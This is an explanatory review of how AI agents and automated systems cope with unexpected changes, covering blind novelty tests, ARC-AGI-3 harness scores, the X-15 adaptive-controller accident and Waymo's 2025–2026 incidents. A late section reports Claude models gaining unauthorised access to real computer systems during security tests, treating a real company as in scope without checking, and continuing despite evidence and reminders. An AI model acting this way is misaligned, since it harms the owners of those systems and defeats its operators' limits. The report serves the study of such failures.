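The full evaluation used 288 changes, 72 of them hidden from the designers. Each trial had 50 games, and the change came after the first 5 to 20. The table shows results for the basic agent, without reinforcement learning. The table has ten rows instead of eight because it divides changes to objects into three kinds.

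| Kind of change | Example | Trials correctly detected | Reaction performance | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A fence blocks access to trees | 96% | 0.96 | 83% |
| Attributes | Birch trees give no rubber | 87% | 0.63 | 59% |
| Representations | Item names are partly scrambled | 85% | 0.75 | 67% |
| Agents | A thief steals the agent's items | 92% | 0.63 | 53% |
| Actions | The rival trades in place of the traders | 61% | 1.03 | 94% |
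| Relations | Traders appear in other places | 96% | 0.71 | 48% |
| Interactions | Traders are sometimes busy | 64% | 0.72 | 65% |
| Environment | Wind moves the player | 92% | 0.44 | 41% |
| Goals | The rival seeks other resources | 70% | 0.99 | 81% |
| Events | Trees rot and regrow | 77% | 0.51 | 49% |

The agent coped best with changes to other characters' actions, which it detected least often, and worst with changes to the environment, which it nearly always detected. Detection may still be useful, because a change that makes little difference is both hard to notice and easy to cope with.

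Comparing agents on the same changes is more informative. Goel and colleagues added a neural network that predicts what other characters will do and flags unlikely actions. For changed goals, the network raised correct detection from 70% to 96%, but the share of games completed only from 81% to 83%. Over all changes, detection rose from 83% to 86% and completion stayed at 64%. In one case, the rival began to mine diamonds first. The agent without the network never detected this but did well anyway, because its own plan happened to start with diamonds.

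Reinforcement learning raised overall completion from 64% to 67%, but adding both components lowered it to 62%. Goel and colleagues think the agent's experiments changed how the other characters behaved, which the network flagged as novel, so the agent spent even more time exploring. They ran each version only once, so these small differences are uncertain.

The basic agent completed 68% of games with changes its designers knew about and 57% of games with hidden changes. The gap may not be because the changes were hidden, since they all concerned the environment, goals or events, which include the two kinds of change the agent handled worst.

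A separate test of an image-based detector shows more clearly what a blind test can reveal. The designers set the detector's alarm threshold using changes they knew about. On those changes, it caught 67% of the real changes and raised false alarms in 19% of ordinary games. On the evaluators' hidden set, it caught 85% and raised false alarms in 30%, so the designers' own test had underestimated both rates.

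Goel and colleagues list counterfactual reasoning among the agent's methods, but they did not compare versions of the agent with and without it, so its contribution is unknown. The closest part of the design is the search for new conditions, in which the agent supposes that it might be able to cut a tree if it held a tool. The agent then picks up a tool and tries, which is an intervention rather than a counterfactual.

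Goel and colleagues also warn that when actions are irreversible and the world doesn't reset, the agent's learning component could make success impossible.

### Repairing the model: HYDRA

The Polycraft agent mostly corrects rules about what an action does. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, which can also correct numbers in a physical model, such as the strength of gravity.

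HYDRA uses its model to predict the sequence of states that a plan should produce, then compares it with the sequence it observes. The inconsistency score is

C = (1/n) Σ γⁱ dᵢ,

where n is the number of observed steps, dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and observed states at step i, and γ is a number below 1. Small errors build up over time, so γ gives later steps less weight. If C exceeds a threshold, HYDRA looks for a repair.

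The designers choose which numbers HYDRA may change and by how much at a time. The program tries a change, simulates the same plan with the altered model and recalculates C. It continues from the most promising repairs, with a preference for short ones, until C falls below the threshold.

In a three-dimensional version of CartPole, HYDRA can adjust 14 numbers up or down, which gives 28 possible changes at each step and about 10 trillion sequences of nine changes. A restricted version of the search keeps changing the same number in the same direction, which leaves 252 sequences of up to nine changes, but it can't repair a model in which two numbers are wrong.

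Mohan and colleagues used this version when they made the cart ten times as heavy. HYDRA had to correct only one number, the cart's mass. It added 1 to the mass nine times, which brought C down to 0.0068, below the threshold of 0.009. HYDRA's score dropped to about 40% of the maximum after the change, then returned to nearly 100% in as few as six games. A neural network that kept learning had to change a policy spread over all its weights. Its score dropped to about 20% and had reached only about 40% after 300 games.

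Other changes gave mixed results. Doubling gravity in CartPole made no difference to HYDRA's performance. Reversing gravity and quadrupling its strength caused a drop from which HYDRA never recovered, probably because no model could have kept the pole under control. In Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds, stronger gravity made the birds fall short, and HYDRA needed about 20 games to recover. In Polycraft, when each tree began to yield five times as many logs, HYDRA raised its estimate of the yield only from two logs to three. Even this inaccurate estimate helped raise its average score from about 10,000 to 15,000 points.

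HYDRA also checks for rewards that differ from its predictions. Mohan and colleagues measured how well this check separates changed levels of Science Birds from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The check scored 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, but 0.54 for a new orange bird and 0.53 for a storm that blew the birds off course.

These were not blind tests of adaptation, because Mohan and colleagues picked published changes that they expected the method to handle, and in each case the changed number was on HYDRA's list. At the time, HYDRA could not add a new process, such as wind, to its model. The experiments show how fast an agent can adapt when its designers have guessed which part of the model might be wrong.

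### Inventing explanations: Coltrane

Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues addressed more of this problem in *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*. Their agent, Coltrane, writes new hypotheses about how its world works. It stores its knowledge as probabilistic programs, which are short programs that make random choices and so assign probabilities to what the agent might see. In Monopoly, for instance, one program generates dice rolls from a distribution, and a more general program generates possible distributions.

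Coltrane keeps a few hypotheses and updates their probabilities after each observation. It also uses statistical tests to check whether any of them fits the data. If none does, it writes new ones by making small changes to the old ones, assuming that most of the game still works as before. Loyall and colleagues call this probabilistic program synthesis.

Suppose the price of Boardwalk, the most expensive property, doubles. Coltrane considers whether only this price has changed, whether Boardwalk's rents have doubled too, whether the same is true of every property of that colour, and so on up to the whole board. If Park Place, which has the same colour, then sells at its usual price, Coltrane can discard the explanations that apply to both properties. While it is still unsure, it chooses moves by simulating many continuations of the game under its current hypotheses.

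Loyall and colleagues first tested Coltrane on 11 changes they knew about. For each change, Coltrane played 100 games with change detection on and 100 with it off. It had three opponents, so an average player would win 25 of every 100 games. The table shows some of the results.

| Change | Games needed to identify it | Wins, detection off | Wins, detection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded dice | 25 | 52 | 50 |
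| Boardwalk and Park Place swap positions | 2 | 45 | 40 |
| Ten times the rent on Virginia Avenue | 2 | 45 | 48 |
| Red properties at a quarter of the price and ten times the rent | 2 | 43 | 64 |
| Boardwalk takes up ten spaces | 4 | 39 | 61 |
| All 11 changes | – | 484 of 1,100 | 545 of 1,100 |

Individually, only the red properties and the enlarged Boardwalk made a clear difference. Both create a strategy that is much better than the usual ones, so knowing about them is useful. Coltrane identified the swapped properties just as quickly, but knowing about them helped it little.

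Independent evaluators then ran about 120 trials of 20 Monopoly games each, mostly with hidden changes. Coltrane reported a change in 66% of the games that had one. It won 50% of its games before the changes and 52% afterwards. It may have adapted well, or many of the hidden changes may have had little effect, as in the internal tests. Running the same trials with detection off would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

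Coltrane did worse in Polycraft, where it detected 64% of hidden changes and made the pogo stick in only 34% of the changed games. The internal tests suggest one reason. When Loyall and colleagues replaced the blocks in the outer wall with another kind, a change that had no bearing on the task, Coltrane detected it every time but scored zero. The planner seems to have run out of time because there were so many new objects to form hypotheses about.

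Coltrane later changed considerably. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) describe a version that makes small edits to an ordinary computer program describing the domain, and needs no preparation for particular changes in that domain. They report that it could restore performance to the earlier level or better in an external evaluation and in their own demonstrations.

### Recovery without detection

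Holder and colleagues similarly conclude from the programme as a whole that an agent's recovery did not depend directly on how accurately it detected changes. Some agents were robust because their method didn't depend on the detail that had changed. Looking for changes also uses time that an agent could spend on its task. The best design therefore depends on how often changes matter and how much time an unnecessary investigation takes.

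They also found that being able to characterise a change did little to help agents adapt to it. This is surprising for agents such as HYDRA and Coltrane, which adapt by revising their description of the world. One explanation is that an agent needs only the part of the description that affects its next decision. HYDRA, for example, benefited from a badly wrong estimate of the number of logs. A fuller description may still help people decide whether to trust the agent.

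Because the hidden changes are secret, reviewers can't easily check the results. Even Loyall and colleagues learned the details of only a few of them. The programme also found no way to measure in advance how difficult a change would be, so a lower score on one hidden set than on another doesn't by itself show that an agent handles those changes less well.

Comparing agents with people on the same changes gives some idea of how difficult the changes are. The NovPhy benchmark did this with changes to the physics of Science Birds, and Holder and colleagues report that people still did better than the agents, despite the agents' progress. That comparison predates today's language models, but researchers have since run a larger test of this kind on them.

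### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. An agent sees a coloured grid and a list of available actions, but nobody tells it what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes one game in which clicking a tile changes its colour. The player has to work out that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours should match a reference colour. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once.

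The score compares the agent with people playing for the first time. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) defines the score for each level as the square of a ratio, the human baseline's number of actions divided by the agent's. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25%. According to *VISTA* (2026), an agent that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, an unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. An agent could score 50% by finishing every level with about 41% more actions than the baseline. People score 100% by definition, so the scale doesn't show what share of people can finish the games.

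Anyone can play and study the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps the others for testing, in a semi-private set and a fully private one. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set because they run on their developers' computers, which exposes the games to those companies to some extent. Systems in its public competition have to run offline.

This separation matters more as new models come out. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that models released after March may have been trained on the public games and could recognise one even without its name. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that finished all 25 public games in 7,518 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. By contrast, *Schema* (2026) reports that models whose training data ended before the games were released score at most 30% with the basic software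 that ARC Prize supplies.

Scores on the unpublished games are also high now, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private set in September 2026, with a standard harness that lets it keep notes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness.

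In the newest results, released on 4 December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter from its developer, and the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The best systems have therefore caught up with the human baseline on this test.

Memory accounts for at least part of the difference between harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing the harness for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so that it kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed older material when there was too much of it. Keeping the reasoning matters because an agent that has to discover the rules by playing can't use what it has discovered if the harness deletes it. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first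 level with the official harness.

ARC-AGI-3 is blind in that developers don't know the rules of the unpublished games, though they know the format and have 25 examples to practise on. Unlike SAIL-ON, it doesn't test whether an agent can detect a change, because the agent always knows when it has started a new game. A high score shows that a system can learn unfamiliar rules quickly when it knows it must, but not that it would notice if the rules of a familiar task changed without warning.

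### Agents that write their own software

People designed the harnesses behind many of the best scores, often after watching earlier attempts fail. Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether models could design and revise harnesses without human help. Each model wrote a harness, played five development games with it, and received the scores and a record of play. It then revised the harness, played the same games again and made a second revision.

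Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort each went through this process three times, producing 27 series of three versions. Lehmann and Vahdati ran all 81 versions on the five development games and on 20 others not used in the revisions, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

| Games | Average score of first version | Average gain after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Five development games | 26.1 | 8.4 |
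| 20 held-out games | 24.5 | 2.8 |

The 95% interval for the held-out gain is −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the revisions may have had no benefit on average, or a useful one. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 6.5 points and could easily miss a smaller one. The difference between the two gains, 5.6 points, is better established, with an interval of 1.8 to 9.8. A developer who looked only at the development games would have overestimated the improvement.

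Results also varied widely around the average. Of the 27 series, 15 improved on the held-out games and 12 got worse. Lehmann and Vahdati repeated the tests for three of the series and confirmed one gain of about 31 points and one loss of about 17. The models never kept an existing version, even though the instructions allowed it. Picking whichever of the three versions had done best on the development games would have raised the held-out gain to 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7. However, Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

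The held-out games were public, so a model could have been trained on them. This makes the study less strict than a test on the private set, though such training would affect the first version of a harness as well as the revised ones.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on the public games from harnesses that change automatically. Lehmann and Vahdati attribute gains of this kind to adapting the harness within each game, where a note about what a button does is likely to be useful on the next level. Their own problem is harder because a revision based on five games has to help in 20 others with different rules.

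## Case reports and records from deployed systems

Unlike the systems in the blind tests, deployed systems also face changes that no evaluator designed. The most detailed accounts of these changes usually come from the organisations that ran the systems or investigated the failures. Operators seldom report surprises that caused no trouble, so published cases can show that a failure occurs, and often how, but not how common it is.

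### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. A bomber carried it up and released it, and it climbed almost out of the atmosphere before gliding back. Its tail surfaces steered it well in thick air but hardly at all near the top of the climb. One of the three aircraft had a controller that adapted to this change in flight. On 15 November 1967, that aircraft broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only fatal one to a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control.

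The controller compared the aircraft's rotation rate with the rate the pilot wanted, and moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the difference. The gain is the amount of movement per unit of difference. If thicker air makes the surfaces ten times as effective, the gain has to fall to a tenth of its value to produce the same response.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller searched for the right gain instead of measuring the air. It raised the gain until the system was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep these oscillations below a preset size.

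The controller worked well on most of its 65 flights. Its designers didn't need an accurate description of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and it compensated for changes to the aircraft, such as a half-inch experimental coating on one side of the tail. For flights out of the atmosphere, NASA considered the aircraft superior to the two with conventional controllers.

But the method assumed that the controller could always detect a dangerous oscillation. A large or rapid command could push the electronics to their limits, and the part that set the gain then could not detect the oscillation, so it raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The oscillation grew until the tail surfaces were moving as fast as they could, about 26 degrees a second, and then sustained itself. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large command in one could leave no control in the other. On an earlier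 flight, a modest pitch command combined with some roll had made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timeline of the last flight. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to produce electrical arcs, which disturbed the aircraft's systems for almost three minutes. The experiment had flown before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. According to NASA (2015), its designers didn't know that the motor, an ordinary commercial part, contained a high-voltage component that would arc in thin air.

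Adams reported warning lights and then the loss of automatic damping in pitch and roll. The aircraft was also drifting off its heading. Its main attitude instrument had two modes but did not show which was in use, and Adams seems to have read it as if it were in the other mode. Ground controllers kept telling him that the flight looked good, the last time 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

The pilot recovered from the spin, but the aircraft was upside down and diving into thicker air. Seven seconds later the adaptive controller began to oscillate, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up.

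The oscillations destroyed the aircraft. Besides the controller, Barshi and colleagues blame managers for not requiring tests of the experiment at altitude, and the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by ending the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. The oscillations would probably not have happened if Adams had switched off the adaptive controller when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. Nobody can repeat the flight to check these judgements, and several of the failures might have been harmless on their own.

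In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated how the X-15 would have flown with a modern adaptive controller. They first simulated it with its original controller and, 80 seconds into the flight, cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80%. The aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, much as the real one had. With the modern controller, which measured more of the aircraft's motion and allowed for the limits of the tail surfaces, it recovered. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

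Their simulation shows only that the newer controller can handle one severe fault that leads to a similar flight. The 80% loss was their assumption about what the electrical fault did. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, so the simulation didn't reproduce the final stage of the accident. Nor did it test how the controller would have coped with the arcing motor or with a pilot who was misreading an instrument.

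The original controller adapted to changes that nobody had specified, provided they altered how the aircraft responded to its tail surfaces and the gain could make up for them. It could not correct the disturbance from the arcing motor, which affected the control system itself. The walking robots that estimate friction and load have a similar strength and limit.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

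On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had prepared its driverless taxis there to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day.

Sometimes, however, a car sent a request for a person to confirm that its choice was the safest. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

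Some of the taxis were also blocking each other. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School points out that staff might then have to free certain cars before others. This is difficult if the remote help system treats every car as a separate case.

A service that copes with isolated problems can fail in a power cut because many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, and 20 people are available to help. On average 10 cars need help at any moment, and more than 20 need it only about 0.15% of the time. Now suppose each car needs help just as often, but a citywide event always causes all of them to need it together. The average is still 10, but during an event 980 cars have to wait, or 960 if the service hires another 20 people.

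Real fleets fall between these extremes. Waiting can increase the number of cars that need help, because a stopped car may block another. The theorems about agents that ask a mentor don't cover this problem, since they assume the mentor answers every question immediately.

Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark traffic lights more decisively. This addresses the cause of the backlog, because one update can replace many requests for confirmation. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency plans and extend its training for first responders. But it didn't publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't work out how much spare capacity would have prevented the backlog.

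### Flood water and closed lanes

Many cars waited too long during the power cut. Four months later, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car failed to stop for a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. As in some of the blind tests, detecting the change did not ensure a good response.

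Later that day, as an interim measure, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, the company decided to recall the software in 3,791 vehicles. The restriction made the cars less likely to encounter water but didn't improve their ability to judge it. Such a restriction works only if the operator can predict where the condition will occur, which is easier for floods than for a burst water main.

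Waymo's cars had more persistent trouble with roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which the cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned about and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

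Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Roadworks are common, and the designers had presumably prepared for the other hazards too, so the second explanation suggests that the software weighed two familiar dangers incorrectly when they appeared together.

In June the company updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when uncertain. It also made more remote help available for cars that entered these zones. By 29 June every driverless car had the update.

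The problem returned in the autumn. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

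Waymo issued two more recalls that month, covering 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

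The new incidents show that the June update did not eliminate the failure, but it may have made it rarer. Seven wrong entries would be a rate of 1% if the cars had met 700 closures, and 0.01% if they had met 70,000. Judging the update requires knowing how many closures the cars met before and after it, and how difficult they were.

When thousands of cars run the same policy, a mistake in the software is present in every car. This is why the estimated share of recalled vehicles with the defect is 100% in both recall filings. But the operator can also change every car at once, as Waymo did on the day of the flood.

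### Why one fixed response is not enough

A fallback is a response that designers prepare for situations an agent can't otherwise handle, usually stopping somewhere safe, handing over to a person or returning to base. Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, argue that no fixed response is enough for events outside the range of situations an agent's designers assumed.

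They describe three ways for a situation to fall outside that scope. An agent may understand what it observes but have no suitable action for that combination of values. For example, a car may have to drive much faster than it did in training. An agent may also receive useful data but lack the concepts to interpret it, like a lane-following system that has never seen snow. Or its sensors may miss what matters, like those of a car near a volcano that can't distinguish lava from rock.

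A fallback needs a trigger, which is hardest to provide in the third case. The car would steer around the lava as if it were rock, and nothing would trigger a stop or a call for help. Adding staff to a remote help centre doesn't solve this, because they receive no request.

Wray and colleagues list eight requirements for a good response. The agent has to survive without first practising on the danger, cope with irreversible changes and incomplete information, and balance several long-term goals. It should also adapt its strategies to an open world, react as quickly as the situation requires, continue its task where possible and improve after only a few such events. A drone that flies home whenever it meets something strange may survive, but it abandons its task and learns nothing. A robot that tries to make a new plan and falls back on a default when time runs out comes closer to meeting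 these requirements, but its time limit is fixed in advance and may be too long for one emergency and needlessly short for another.

Waymo's cases support part of this argument. Stopping would have been right at the flooded road but was harmful at many of the dark traffic lights, and stopping in a fast freeway lane could be dangerous. So "stop if unsure" isn't safe everywhere, even for one kind of vehicle in one year. How long a car can safely wait for an answer also depends on its surroundings.

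The proposed solution is less certain. Wray and colleagues suggest that agents should quickly assess general features of a situation, such as its urgency and how much control they have, and use these to decide whether to plan, wait or get away. They take the idea from theories of human emotion, because people generally cope well with unfamiliar situations. But they haven't built such an agent, and people don't always cope well. During Adams's flight, ground control had several signs of a malfunction but carried on with the planned experiments.

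Engineers can also test a fixed fallback thoroughly. A more flexible system would need to choose well among its responses when something goes wrong, and its designers would have to check those choices in situations they can't list. For now it seems sensible to keep fallbacks simple, vary them by place, and test them with a whole fleet in trouble as well as a single car.

### Mistaking real systems for simulated ones

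Language-model agents can mistake a real system for a simulated one. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

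At first the models had good reason to believe their instructions. Suppose an agent starts 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then finds five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The odds that it is in the real world rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of 71%. But if the agent explains away each piece as a detail of an unusually realistic simulation, the probability stays at 1%, however much evidence it finds.

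Something similar happened in the most serious incident. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so once it had committed to a course of action.

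In July Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. It now thinks this explanation relied too much on what the models said they believed. When researchers replayed the most serious incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention that they might be real but took much the same actions. It gave up its original plan only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet. The failure was therefore partly due to recklessness, and being better at telling real systems from simulated ones might not have been enough to prevent it.

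One of the other models eventually recognised that its surroundings were real and stopped, though in most replays it continued. Another correctly identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise without checking.

Reminders lost their effect quickly. In replays, researchers reminded the model from the most serious incident which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped immediately in 90% of cases when the reminder came just before its next action, but when the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%. A warning at the start of a task may therefore do little once an agent has been working for hours.

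Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the system was real. Anthropic has since added such tests. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the original model. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do in a real system.

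The company also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. In most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to make this mistake, so dividing four by 481 million would understate the failure rate. Only 9.2 million contained signs of internet access that needed a closer look, and some of those were probably false alarms.

### Replaying events with a change

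In Anthropic's replays, researchers cut a recorded transcript at a chosen point, change the evidence or add a message, and let the model continue. The replays aren't strict counterfactuals because the model's random choices differ each time, so researchers run many and compare how often each action occurs. Along with other analyses, the replays led the company to change its explanation of what had gone wrong.

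Developers of self-driving cars can test software on recorded drives. The simplest method is to reconstruct the scene from the car's sensor data and let the software drive through it again. This works less well when the new route is far from the recorded one, because the car never recorded the view from there.

Generative models can fill in views that were not recorded. In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which produces simulated camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser light). It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can replay a drive with the car acting differently, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can also rearrange the road, or describe a rare event such as a tornado in words and have the model generate it.

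Simulation could expose Waymo's driving software to far more rare events than its cars will ever meet. However, Waymo presented its simulation system mainly through examples of what it can generate, and realistic scenes are not evidence of better driving. Stronger evidence would come from comparing two versions of the software, one developed with the generated events and one without, on difficult situations that the fleet meets later. The 2026 recalls can't settle whether the generated events improve driving, because they reveal only the failures that simulation did not prevent.

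Simulating the physics accurately is also difficult. To find out whether the car at the flooded road should have stopped, engineers would need to know how deep the water was and how the car would move in it. The sensors may have recorded only the water's surface. Engineers could try a range of depths, but each result would depend on the simulator's assumptions about water.

Designers can also miss a failure in simulation if they don't think to look for it. Jeb Orr, who worked on the review of the X-15 accident, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the controller's oscillation. The reviewers studied the oscillation with a mathematical approximation from the early twentieth century that predicts when this kind of control system will oscillate.
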